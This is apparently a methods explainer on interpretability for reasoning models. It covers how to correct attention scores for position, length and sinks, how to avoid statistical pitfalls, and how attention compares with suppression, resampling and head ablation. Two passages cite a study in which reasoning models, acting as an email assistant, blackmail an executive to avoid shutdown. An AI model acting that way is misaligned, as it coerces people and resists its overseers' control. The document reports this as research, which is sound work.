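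An analyst can correct for both effects by dividing each weight by the average weight that the same head gives at the same position and distance in other traces. With few traces, it is enough to average within bands of position and distance, such as 0–100, 100–300 and 300–1,000 tokens. The averages must come from traces on other problems, or a genuine peak will raise the baseline it is compared against.

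Both corrections can overcompensate. If a token always receives half the attention in every later row, its uncorrected average is 0.5 at any position, so position creates no bias. Multiplying row *i* by *i* would then favour a token nine tenths of the way through the trace over one a tenth of the way through by a factor of 1.7. The uncorrected scores therefore belong in the results alongside the corrected ones. A sentence that ranks highly on both is a stronger candidate than one that ranks highly on only one.

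### Weaker links in longer traces

Trace length dilutes attention in the same way as position. Suppose one key has a logit 8 higher than all the others. Its attention weight among *T* tokens is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + T - 1}$$

which is 0.41 for 4,208 tokens and 0.08 for 32,768. The query and the key match equally well in both cases, but there are 7.8 times as many other tokens to share the attention. A program that keeps only weights above 0.1 would find this link in the short trace and miss it in the long one. To keep the weight at 0.41, the logit would have to be ln 7.8 ≈ 2.1 higher.

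*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that adding a token to a softmax always lowers the weights of the existing ones, and that attention becomes more dispersed as the text grows if the logits stay within fixed limits. The paper measures dispersion by dividing the entropy of the weights, −Σ *p* ln *p*, by its maximum, ln *T*. This ratio is 0 if one token receives all the attention and 1 if all tokens receive the same amount, and it approaches 1 as *T* grows. In the example above, it rises from 0.67 to 0.94.

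The proof requires bounded logits, and a longer text has more chances to contain an exceptionally large one. Vasylenko and colleagues give a formula for normally distributed logits in which the largest logit grows roughly with the square root of ln *T*. With a standard deviation of 2, the largest logit would rise by about 0.9 between the short and the long trace, less than half the increase required in the example. But logits in a trained model are not random draws, so the actual dilution has to be measured.

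In *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026), a routing gate uses a softmax to allocate capacity between tokens. It gave the relevant tokens 99.2% of the capacity at a length of 128, 67.3% at 8,192 and 6.6% at 262,144. These figures fit the paper's rule that the share falls with length *L* as 1/(1 + α*L*). With α set to match the middle figure, the rule gives 99.2% and 6.0% for the other two. This fit is weak evidence about the attention heads of a reasoning model, because it comes from a routing gate with a fixed softmax temperature.

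Dilution in trained language models can be much milder. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied guardrails, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They placed a short unsafe passage in neutral Wikipedia text and measured how much attention it received from the token used to make the decision. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 in the six models they analysed. This drop is small for a 128-fold increase in length, so the models evidently kept much of their focus on the passage, at least on average over all heads and layers.

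To help separate dilution from other effects of length, Chen, Wu and Hu filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage instead of neutral filler. Attention to the passage was then higher at 32,768 words than at 256. The detection rate for unsafe text, averaged over all their guardrails, fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with neutral filler. An analyst could adapt the filler condition to a reasoning trace by inserting neutral text between two linked sentences and measuring how much their link weakens.

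The paper also offers the density ratio, which is easier to compare across lengths. It divides the attention per token in the passage by the attention per token in the surrounding text. In the example with a logit advantage of 8, the ratio is *e*⁸, or about 2,981, for both traces, because all the weights shrink by the same factor. The ratio measures a head's preference, while the weight measures how much of the head's output depends on the token. The weight of 0.08 is still correct for the long trace, so the equal ratios don't mean that the link contributes as much as it did in the short one.

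Some models reduce dilution by design. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large document collections to dispersion, and tests a softmax that multiplies the logits by a factor proportional to ln *T*. If the scaled logit advantage were 8 at 4,208 tokens, it would be almost 10 at 32,768, and the weight would be 0.39 instead of the 0.08 it would be if the advantage stayed at 8. Recomputing such a model's weights requires applying the same factor.

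### Kurtosis depends on the number of sentences

The kurtosis that analysts use to find receiver heads has a ceiling that depends on the number of sentences. If one of *n* sentences has a high score and all the others have the same low score, the kurtosis is

$$\kappa = n - 2 + \frac{1}{n-1}$$

regardless of how high the peak is. This follows from treating the scores as zeros and ones. If a fraction *p* of the sentences scores 1, the kurtosis is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 3, and setting *p* = 1/*n* gives the formula. A single peak therefore has a kurtosis of 142 among 144 sentences and 1,128 among 1,130, about eight times as much for the same pattern.

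The effect differs between heads, so it can change their order as well as their values:

| Pattern of scores | 144 sentences | 1,130 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | 142 | 1,128 |
| Three peaks | 46 | 375 |
| Peaks at about 1% of sentences (1 and 11) | 142 | 101 |
| Even attention, no preferences | 5.0 | 8.6 |

In the short trace, the head with peaks at 1% of sentences ranks above the head with three peaks. In the long trace, the order reverses, although neither head has changed its behaviour. This may partly explain why Rosser and colleagues found different receiver heads at different lengths.

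In the last row of the table, the head spreads its attention evenly, with no peaks, so the kurtosis comes from position alone. This row assumes sentences of equal length, no question before the trace and the usual four-sentence gap. The first few sentences score higher than the rest, which is enough to raise the kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A kurtosis of 5 or even 8 is therefore not evidence that a head selects particular sentences.

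Averaging kurtosis over traces of different lengths can also give longer traces more influence. Bogdan and colleagues' traces average 144 sentences, and the confidence interval they give implies a standard deviation of about 59. A trace of 250 sentences could contribute five times as much to a head's average as one of 50 sentences with the same kind of peak. Ranking the heads within each trace and then averaging the ranks gives every trace the same influence. Chen, Wu and Hu similarly average each head's density-ratio rank over all eight text lengths to find heads that stand out consistently.

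To compare traces of different lengths, the analyst can split the long one into stretches of 144 sentences and calculate the kurtosis within each stretch. This measures something slightly different, because a sentence that stands out in its stretch may not stand out in the whole trace. Dividing the kurtosis by *n* is simpler, but it is fair only if the number of peaks stays the same as the trace grows. If the number of important steps grows in proportion to trace length, this correction would make long traces look less selective than they are.

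### Removing attention sinks

A sink inside the trace can almost entirely determine a head's kurtosis. Suppose that 140 of 144 sentences score 0.0002, three important ones score 0.0010, and the sentence containing the sink scores 0.0100. The kurtosis is 137. A head with the same sink but no important sentences has a kurtosis of 142, so it would wrongly rank higher. If the program drops the sink's sentence, the first head's kurtosis is 46, and the second has no peaks left.

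After removing the sink's column from the attention matrix, the analyst has to decide whether to leave the remaining weights as they are or to renormalise them, dividing each row by its new total so that it sums to one again. Consider two later tokens that attend to sentences A and B:

| | Sink | A | B | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Second token | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

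Dropping the sink without renormalising gives A an average of 0.048 and B an average of 0.243. After renormalising, the first token's weights on A and B become 0.75 and 0.25, and the second token's become 0.10 and 0.60, so A and B have the same average, 0.425. Only 2% of the first token's attention went to the text, but renormalising makes its weights count as much as the second token's.

Dropping is therefore better for measuring how much attention a sentence receives. Renormalising shows how a head distributes its attention outside the sink, and it allows comparisons between heads with very different sinks. If every row gives the sink the same share, renormalising multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves the kurtosis unchanged. Reporting the average share that went to the sink shows how much of a head's attention the remaining scores describe.

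*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses attention to decide which tokens matter most in training, chooses a compromise. It sets the first *K* weights to the average weight, 1/*n* for a response of *n* tokens, and rescales the others so that the total is still one:

$$a'_t = \frac{1}{n} \ \text{for } t \le K, \qquad a'_t = a_t\,\frac{1 - K/n}{\sum_{q>K} a_q} \ \text{for } t > K$$

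On manual inspection, the first tokens in that paper's data were mostly unimportant opening phrases. A reasoning trace often opens by restating the problem, so the same rule could hide a sentence that the model attends to later. The rule also misses sinks elsewhere. A safer procedure is to look for tokens that draw high attention in most heads and from nearly all later tokens, then check whether the same kind of token, such as a line break, does the same in unrelated traces.

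Sinks also make dilution worse. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a sink that always takes half of the attention does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand, because the remaining half has to cover far more text. Before comparing raw weights across lengths, an analyst should check whether the sink's share has changed, since a growing sink can also weaken a link.

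### Problems as the unit of analysis

The twenty traces contain about 2,900 sentences and 84,000 tokens, but the tokens are not independent observations. Neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence, and sentences in one trace share a problem, a method and a style. The two traces that Bogdan and colleagues took from each problem also share the question and probably much of the early reasoning. The number of independent observations is therefore closer to ten, the number of problems.

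A standard formula for clustered data shows how much the dependence matters. If each problem contributes *m* sentences and the scores of two sentences from the same problem have a correlation of ρ, then *N* sentences carry as much information about an overall average as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 288 sentences per problem and a small correlation of 0.05, 2,884 sentences are worth about 188. If the traces were eight times as long, there would be 23,000 sentences, but they would be worth only 198. Longer traces therefore add very little evidence about reasoning in general, and new problems are much more valuable.

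The simplest solution is to calculate one result per problem, such as the difference between the average scores of planning and computation, and test only those results. Bootstrapping can provide a confidence interval by repeatedly sampling the problems at random with replacement and redoing the whole calculation on each sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, notes that bootstrapping can reuse saved activations, so it requires no new runs of the model.

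Bogdan and colleagues followed this principle when they split the data by problem to test whether the same heads stood out. But when they compared sentence categories in Llama-8B, they paired scores within each response, which treated the two traces of a problem as independent. For the sentence-category classifier, they kept each response entirely in the training or the test data, but the two responses to a problem could be in different sets. This may have made the classifier's accuracy look slightly better than it would be on new problems.

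*LongGuard* has a similar weakness. It reports that attention to the unsafe passage correlated with the models' decisions even after controlling for length (*r* = 0.56, *p* < 0.0001). The calculation uses 48 data points, from six models at eight lengths each. Measurements of the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the *p*-value is too small, although the correlation may be real.

### Testing 1,920 heads

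If an analyst tests all 1,920 heads of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at the usual 5% level, about 96 will pass by chance even if none has a real effect. At 1%, about 19 would pass, more than the 16 heads that the main analysis in *Thought Anchors* counts as receiver heads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this problem, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Because the standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, it found some that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

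The paper repeats the demonstration with a language model with random parameters. Several features of its activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive or negative, but none of these correlations remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The simplest such correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,920 heads and a significance level of 0.05, a result needs a *p*-value below 0.000026.

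Ten problems can't produce such a small *p*-value in a sign-flip test, which measures how often an average as large as the observed one would appear if each problem's result had a random sign. Ten problems have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. At least 17 problems are needed for any head to pass. With fewer, the analyst has to test a small group of heads chosen in advance, or their average, instead of all the heads.

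Choosing and testing heads on the same traces leads to a different error. If 1,920 heads differed only by random noise, the 16 highest would still lie 2.7 standard deviations above the average. They would look exceptional in a test on the same data but average on new traces. To avoid this, the analyst can divide the problems into five groups, select heads on four, score the sentences in the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the test group once. Both traces from a problem must stay in the same group.

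### Position-matched and shuffled baselines

A test also needs a baseline, which is the result we would expect if the sentences' content made no difference. This baseline is rarely zero, because position, length and attention sinks produce peaks regardless of content.

A position-matched baseline compares each sentence with sentences from other problems at the same point in the trace. Suppose a sentence in the first tenth of a trace scores 0.0006 and one in the last tenth scores 0.0004. If the averages for those positions are 0.0005 and 0.0002, the later sentence scores twice its average and the earlier one only 1.2 times, even though the earlier one has the higher raw score. The analyst can match sentences by length in the same way, which also removes much of the bias from pooling.

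To compare categories, the program can repeatedly shuffle the category labels among sentences in the same tenth of a trace and recalculate the difference in scores. If planning sentences score higher only because of where they occur, the shuffled labels will give almost the same difference. Thousands of repetitions take little time because the program reuses the saved scores.

The other approach is to shuffle the sentences and rerun the model. A sentence that draws high attention wherever it appears probably does so because of its wording or punctuation. If the peak disappears, the attention depended on the sentence's place in the argument. A shuffled trace is unlike anything the model was trained on, so the model's attention heads may not behave normally. Shuffling whole paragraphs is a milder test because it keeps more of the text intact.

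With *B* random shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, so 20 shuffles are enough for a single test at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 1,920 heads would require 38,399. Running that many is feasible when shuffling labels but not when shuffling texts, because each shuffled text needs its own pass through the model.

A more efficient method is to put all the heads on a common scale and record only the largest value among them in each shuffle. A head passes if its actual value exceeds this maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles. This automatically accounts for the number of heads, and it is less strict than Bonferroni's correction when many heads behave alike.

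Comparisons between heads also need a baseline matched by layer. Bogdan and colleagues measured how consistently the top 16 heads attend to the same sentences, and compared them with randomly selected heads. But high-kurtosis heads are mostly in the later layers of Qwen-14B, and heads in neighbouring layers may be more consistent just because they are close together. Drawing the random heads from the same layers, as Bogdan and colleagues did when they switched heads off in another experiment, would remove this difference.

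The table lists the choices discussed here, the bias each can introduce and a way to check for it.

| Choice | Possible bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over a sentence's tokens | Favours short sentences if one token draws most of the attention | Repeat with sums |
| Sum over a sentence's tokens | Favours long sentences if attention spreads evenly | Repeat with means, or compare sentences of equal length |
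| Maximum | Favours pairs of long sentences and isolated outliers | Compare only pairs of similar size |
| Average over heads | Hides links that few heads show | Keep results for each head |
| Fixed blocks | Mixes neighbouring sentences and splits peaks | Shift the boundaries by half a block |
| Column average | Favours early text if attention is even, late text if it is local | Divide by the expected weight at that position and distance |
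| Raw weights at different trace lengths | Links look weaker in longer traces | Add the density ratio |
| Kurtosis | Grows with the number of sentences | Use ranks within each trace, or stretches with equal numbers of sentences |
| Keeping a sink | One column determines the ranking of heads | Recalculate without it |
| Renormalising after removing a sink | Magnifies rows that gave the text little attention | Compare with unnormalised weights and report the sink's share |
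| Counting tokens or sentences as independent | Makes results look too certain | Calculate one result per problem |
| Testing every head | Produces false positives | Compare with the largest value in each shuffle |
| Selecting and testing heads on the same traces | Exaggerates the effect | Divide the data by problem |

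## Testing attention measures by intervention

Correcting for pooling, position and length makes attention scores easier to compare, but even a corrected score cannot show whether the model would have continued differently without a given sentence. To find out, researchers have to intervene by replacing the sentence and letting the model continue from there, blocking all attention to it, or switching off the heads that attend to it.

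### Why a large weight can have a small effect

When a program blocks one token, the softmax passes that token's share of attention to the others in proportion to their existing weights, as Wei and colleagues show in an appendix. Let *w* be the token's weight, *v* its value vector and *r* the weighted average of the other value vectors. The head's output is *wv* + (1 − *w*)*r* before the intervention and *r* afterwards, so it changes by

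$$r - \big(wv + (1-w)\,r\big) = w\,(r - v)$$

The change therefore depends on both the token's weight and how much its value differs from the rest. Using single numbers instead of vectors, suppose a token has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 1.0, and the others average 1.1. Blocking the token changes the output by 0.06. If the token instead had a weight of only 0.05 but a value of 5, and the others still averaged 1.1, blocking it would change the output by 0.195, more than three times as much.

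When attention to one sentence is blocked, other parts of the text can also supply the same information. In the trace about binary digits, the model works out the number 419,430 in sentence 32, repeats it in sentence 33 and calculates it again in sentence 58. If a program blocks attention to one of these sentences, later tokens can take the number from another. A sentence can also shape the whole trace while receiving little attention. Once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, later tokens can continue from the conversion itself and need not attend to the decision.

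Wei and colleagues tried a shortcut that sets a sentence's attention weights to zero in one layer and estimates the effect on the output without running the remaining layers. They tested it by removing the sentences it ranked highest and measuring how much less probable the later text became. Even with the best layer they found, the shortcut scored only 36 to 55% as high as the better version of the *Thought Anchors* masking method on GSM8K, across four reasoning models. The effect of attention in a single layer therefore appears to be a poor guide to its effect on the text.

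### Replacing a sentence and regenerating the trace

For each sentence in their twenty traces, Bogdan and colleagues had the model write 100 new continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. In the first set, the model can write something else in the sentence's place. In the second, the sentence stays. (Each set serves two neighbouring sentences, so a trace needs about 100 continuations per sentence, not 200.)

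The model often replaces a sentence with a near copy, which reveals little about the original's importance. Bogdan's team therefore used a small language model to turn sentences into vectors, and kept only the continuations whose first sentence had a cosine similarity below 0.8 with the original. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance. If *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations that end in answer *a* with the original sentence, and *p*′(*a*) is the share after a different one, it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

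$$D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose 80% of the continuations reach the answer 19 with the original sentence and 40% without it, and the rest give 20. The importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38. If an answer occurred only without the original sentence, the divergence would be infinite, so a program has to add a small amount to every count.

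Random variation gives even an irrelevant sentence a score above zero. With two possible answers and 100 continuations in each set, that score averages about 0.01. If only ten of the replacements differ enough in meaning to count, the average rises to about 0.055. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates based on fewer than ten such replacements are unreliable.

They also measured how much one sentence affects a later one, by comparing how often a sentence similar in meaning to the later one appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about printing page numbers, the plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of a sentence like "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. Such figures include indirect effects, because the earlier sentence may act through the sentences in between.

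### Does attention predict the effect of resampling?

To compare attention with resampling, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the size of each sentence's effects on later sentences, leaving out the nearest four. Within each trace, they correlated this average with the sentence's score from the top 64 receiver heads, the heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. They used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings rather than raw values. The table also includes their comparisons with attention suppression, the second test:

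| Measures compared | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and resampling | .22 | .17 to .30 |
| Receiver-head score and suppression | .19 | .10 to .28 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |

The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Bogdan's team accept that it is weak to moderate but stress that it is consistent. They suggest receiver-head scores may still be useful because they take little computation.

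The correlation of .22 can also be read less favourably. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the sentence with more attention would have the larger effect in 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Only about 18% of the sentences in the top tenth by attention would also be in the top tenth by effect. Noise in the resampling scores lowers the correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. But position affects both measures and could create some correlation by itself.

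Receiver-head attention and counterfactual importance only partly agree on which categories of sentence matter most. Planning and uncertainty sentences scored high on both. Self-checking sentences were among the three most attended categories but had lower counterfactual importance. A model may attend to a check that doesn't change its answer, especially if the check confirms an earlier result.

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated the resampling test on invented criminal cases. They generated 92 cases with Claude and focused on the 18 where the model's verdict varied most between runs. They tested these with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 continuations, and tested five cases with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 10. In both models, the influential sentences mostly restated facts of the case. They suspect that legal judgment depends more on combining facts, and mathematics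 more on planning.

Average attention correlated only weakly with causal importance (Pearson *r* = .23), and most of the influential sentences received less attention than average. The verdict sentence did not attend to them especially either. But JeaniceK and colleagues averaged attention over the trace, and recent text dominated that average, so the result does not test receiver heads. Their example of the attention analysis comes from the small Qwen model. If the correlation does too, it rests on five cases and very noisy importance scores. The project took five days, and they say the sample may have been too small.

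Resampling is an imperfect standard for judging attention because it can also miss effects. If the model writes the same idea again a few sentences later, the answer can stay the same even though the idea was essential. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by resampling repeatedly until the idea no longer appears anywhere later in the trace. It tests four reasoning models in a scenario where the model, acting as a company's email assistant, can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The ordinary resampling measure showed little difference between categories of sentence, but planning sentences stood out once the idea was fully removed. Some of the disagreement between attention and resampling may therefore come from effects that resampling misses.

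### Blocking attention to a sentence

Attention suppression isolates the direct link between two sentences. Bogdan and colleagues keep the text fixed and block all later attention to one sentence, in every layer and head. A single pass then shows how the predictions for all later tokens change. If *p*<sub>t</sub> is the normal prediction at token *t* and *p̃*<sub>t</sub> the prediction under suppression, the effect of sentence *b* on a later sentence *a* is

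$$E_{ab} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t \in a} \ln D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \tilde p_t\big)$$

This calculation does not need a special kernel. The text before the suppressed sentence is unchanged, so the program can reuse that text's keys and values from an ordinary pass. It then leaves out the suppressed sentence's keys and values and processes the rest of the trace with the original position numbers. *OBC-Prune* (2026), a method for making reasoning models smaller, also saves the keys and values of an ordinary pass before scoring each passage by suppression.

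Because the formula averages logarithms, it can rank sentences differently than the mean change would. Suppose suppression changes three tokens of a four-token sentence by 0.001 and the fourth by 2, while it changes all four tokens of another sentence by 0.1. The first sentence has the larger mean change (0.50 against 0.10) but the smaller mean logarithm (−5.0 against −2.3). The logarithm also gives great influence to tokens with almost no change, and rounding errors can determine their values.

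According to Wei and colleagues, the *Thought Anchors* paper specifies the logarithm but the published code omits it. When they tried both versions on GSM8K, the one without the logarithm did better for all four models. For Qwen3-8B, that version scored 161 in the removal test, compared with 99 for the version with the logarithm. Anyone who repeats the analysis should therefore report which version they used.

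Suppression and resampling effects correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces. Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different kinds of influence and that resampling is noisy. The correlation was higher for nearby sentences, as they expected, because fewer indirect routes connect those sentences.

However, distance alone could produce some of this agreement. Sentences usually affect the ones right after them most, so two measures can correlate just because both decline with distance. Calculating the correlation separately for pairs one, two, three and more sentences apart would remove this effect. The better-supported pairs, those fewer than five sentences apart, are also rare in long traces. They make up 5% of all pairs in a trace of 144 sentences, but 0.7% in one of 1,130.

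The correlation of .19 between receiver-head scores and suppression is surprisingly low. If no head attends to a sentence, suppressing attention to it changes nothing, so the two measures should be somewhat related by construction. One likely reason is that suppression affects all 1,920 heads, while the score covers only 64. Another is that suppression removes the whole sentence, while the score averages over its tokens and can favour short sentences. Repeating the comparison with the score summed over tokens instead of averaged would test the second explanation.

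Shared wording can also create strong links. Working with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, JeaniceK and colleagues found that the third sentence of one trace strongly affected the nineteenth. Both contain "The prosecution says" and mention a legal threshold, so the model may have copied the phrase. Copying may also explain one of the links that Bogdan and colleagues highlight in the trace about binary digits, between two sentences that mention leading zeros. Measuring the effect without tokens that also occur in the suppressed sentence would show how much of a link depends on repeated words.

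### Inputs unlike those seen in training

The main objection to suppression is that it puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. For example, a trace may contain the words "earlier I thought it would be 20 bits" when the program has blocked the sentence that gave 20. The model's predictions may then change because the text no longer makes sense, even if the number played no part in the later reasoning. If the blocked sentence contains an attention sink, many heads also have to put a large share of their attention elsewhere, regardless of what the sentence means.

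Bogdan and colleagues answer this objection with the correlations in the table. Resampling uses only text that the model writes itself, so it does not create such gaps, and suppression still agrees with it to some extent, which shows that suppression picks up more than artefacts. But with a correlation of .20, artefacts could still make up most of an individual score, and Bogdan's team list the problem among their limitations.

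Unnatural interventions can also hide real effects. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the outcome, but sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. These experiments changed the text instead of blocking attention, so they are only indirect evidence about suppression.

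Matched controls offer a more direct check. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied suppression to addition problems solved by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at three stages of training, with outputs of at most 2,048 tokens. Dalton compared steps that use a carried digit with randomly chosen steps. Any gap in the text can disturb the model, so only the difference between the two groups is evidence that the carries matter. After the final stage of training, the carry steps scored higher than the controls.

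Dalton also let the models write new text under suppression and counted how often the corresponding digit of the answer changed. This count is useful because a large change in predictions does not necessarily make the answer wrong. Olmo's middle training stage was about as sensitive to carry steps as the final one, but its written reasoning did not improve accuracy as much.

Dalton's importance score is the largest effect on any later step or on the answer. This maximum would pick up more noise in a trace with a thousand later steps than in a short addition problem, so controls for a long trace should come from similar positions.

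### Switching off receiver heads

Head ablation removes the output of selected heads while the model generates a new trace. It tests whether the model needs those heads, not whether a particular sentence matters. Bogdan and colleagues chose 32 MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 10 and 90% of the time and ran the model 16 times on each. They removed the heads with the highest kurtosis, then compared the accuracy with that of a model missing an equal number of other heads from the same layers:

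| Heads removed, of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads did not significantly change accuracy, whether they were receiver or control heads. When 512 were removed, the accuracy gap between the two conditions was significant (*p* = .02), and it remained so when Bogdan and colleagues excluded unfinished runs. They conclude that receiver heads are more critical for reasoning than other heads.

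The results support this only for a very broad definition of receiver heads. The 512 heads are over a quarter of the model's heads, whereas the main attention analysis used 16. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that those 16 matter more than others. Removing the control heads lowered accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, almost three quarters of the 36.4-point drop from removing the receiver heads. Adjusting for the three group sizes tested would also raise the *p*-value to about .05.

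The experiment also does not show why the receiver heads matter. Removing a head stops everything it does, including any attention to the question. A more specific test would leave the heads in place and block only their attention to the highest-scoring sentences. The control could block the same heads' attention to other sentences of similar length and position.

In some late layers, most heads were in the top 512, so too few others remained for a random control group. Bogdan and colleagues used the heads with the lowest kurtosis instead, so some heads were in both groups. The overlap makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but the lowest-kurtosis heads may also be less important than average, which would exaggerate the difference.

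Of these tests, the ablation runs come closest to long traces, with some exceeding 10,000 tokens. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that such length gives the model many chances to correct errors, which could explain why accuracy fell only after many heads were removed. They set the output limit at 16,384 tokens, although the paper also gives it as 2¹⁶, which is 65,536. The correlations between attention and the other interventions come from much shorter traces. The twenty mathematical traces averaged 4,208 tokens, and one of the legal examples had fewer than 30 sentences.

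An informal follow-up combined ablation with resampling on a single MATH problem, using R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Ablating receiver heads doubled the counterfactual importance of planning sentences and reduced that of calculations. But ablating random heads also made planning sentences more important, while the importance of the other categories fell to about zero. The experiment used 12 continuations. If that means 12 per set, an irrelevant sentence would score about 0.08 by chance, so these changes could easily be noise.

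### The cost at 32,768 tokens

A trace of 32,768 tokens has about 1,130 sentences, and suppression needs one pass for each. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needs 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per pass, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ in total. A GPU that sustains 150 trillion operations per second would take about three hours. Reusing the keys and values of the text before each sentence reduces this to just over an hour and a half, because each pass then processes only the later tokens.

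Memory is a more immediate problem. Unlike the attention analysis, suppression needs the model's scores for every possible next token, which take about 10 GB in a 2-byte format. Comparing normal and suppressed predictions requires two such sets, or 40 GB if the program converts them to float32. It is better to compute the divergences in chunks of, say, 512 tokens, which need about 300 MB per set in float32. The program can also save the final hidden states, which take 336 MB, instead of the normal scores, and recalculate the scores for each chunk.

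Resampling takes far longer. At 100 continuations per sentence, the model has to write 113,000 of them. If the new traces are about as long as the original, the continuations average half that length and total 1.85 billion tokens. A GPU generating 1,000 tokens per second would need three weeks for one trace. A trace of average length in *Thought Anchors* would take about eight hours at the same speed. Resampling requires about 100 times as many operations as the faster form of suppression, and the model has to generate the new tokens one after another.

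Asking for an early answer takes much less compute. JeaniceK and colleagues added "VERDICT:" after each sentence and compared the model's scores for "innocent" and "guilty", which takes only a few extra tokens per sentence if the program reuses the earlier keys and values. However, this measures only what the model would answer at that point. When Bogdan and colleagues forced early answers, calculations appeared most important. The method missed the decision to convert the number to decimal, which had the largest effect under resampling.

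### Screening with attention

Macar and colleagues suggest making resampling more efficient by choosing which positions to resample most. Attention scores can guide this choice, but testing only the highest-scoring sentences would be a mistake. If attention and effect size have a correlation of .22, and assuming normal distributions again, the 100 sentences with the most attention in a trace of 1,130 would include only about 17 of the 100 with the largest effects. The analyst would also not find out which of the others had been missed.

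A better design combines high-scoring sentences with a random sample of the rest:

1. Score all 1,130 sentences by attention and correct the scores for position.
2. Select the 60 highest-scoring sentences and 60 of the other 1,070 at random, drawing equally from each tenth of the trace.
3. Suppress attention to each of the 120 sentences and count the effects above a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Resample 12 sentences from each group, with 100 continuations per sentence.

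At the speeds assumed above, the suppression takes about 20 minutes and the resampling about 11 hours. Suppose 9 of the 60 high-scoring sentences have a large effect, compared with 3 of the 60 random ones. Attention is then a useful guide, because selecting sentences by it triples the success rate. But 3 in 60 corresponds to about 54 of the other 1,070 sentences, so the high-scoring set contains only 9 of roughly 63 influential sentences. The estimate of 54 is rough, since 3 in 60 is compatible with anything from about 18 to 147. Even if none of the 60 random sentences had a large effect, around 50 of the others still could.

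For a single trace, the analyst has time to suppress every sentence and can screen only at the resampling step. With twenty traces, suppression would take 30 to 60 hours, so screening at both steps makes more sense. The analyst can also save time by suppressing passages of ten sentences first, then testing the individual sentences in those with large effects. Suppressing a passage can reveal influence that suppressing single sentences misses, for example when two neighbouring sentences state the same result. However, a larger gap disturbs the text more, so passages need random controls of the same length.

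To compare kinds of sentences, an analyst can spread the resampling over many traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to offer candidates an interview. For each of eight résumés, the model wrote 500 traces for each version of the candidate's name. They resampled only once from each sentence, then sorted the sentences into 32 groups by meaning and averaged the effects within each group. Averaging over hundreds of similar sentences gives a reliable result even though a single continuation gives almost no information about one sentence. The same approach could test whether planning sentences in long traces have larger effects than calculations, without generating 100 continuations for every sentence.
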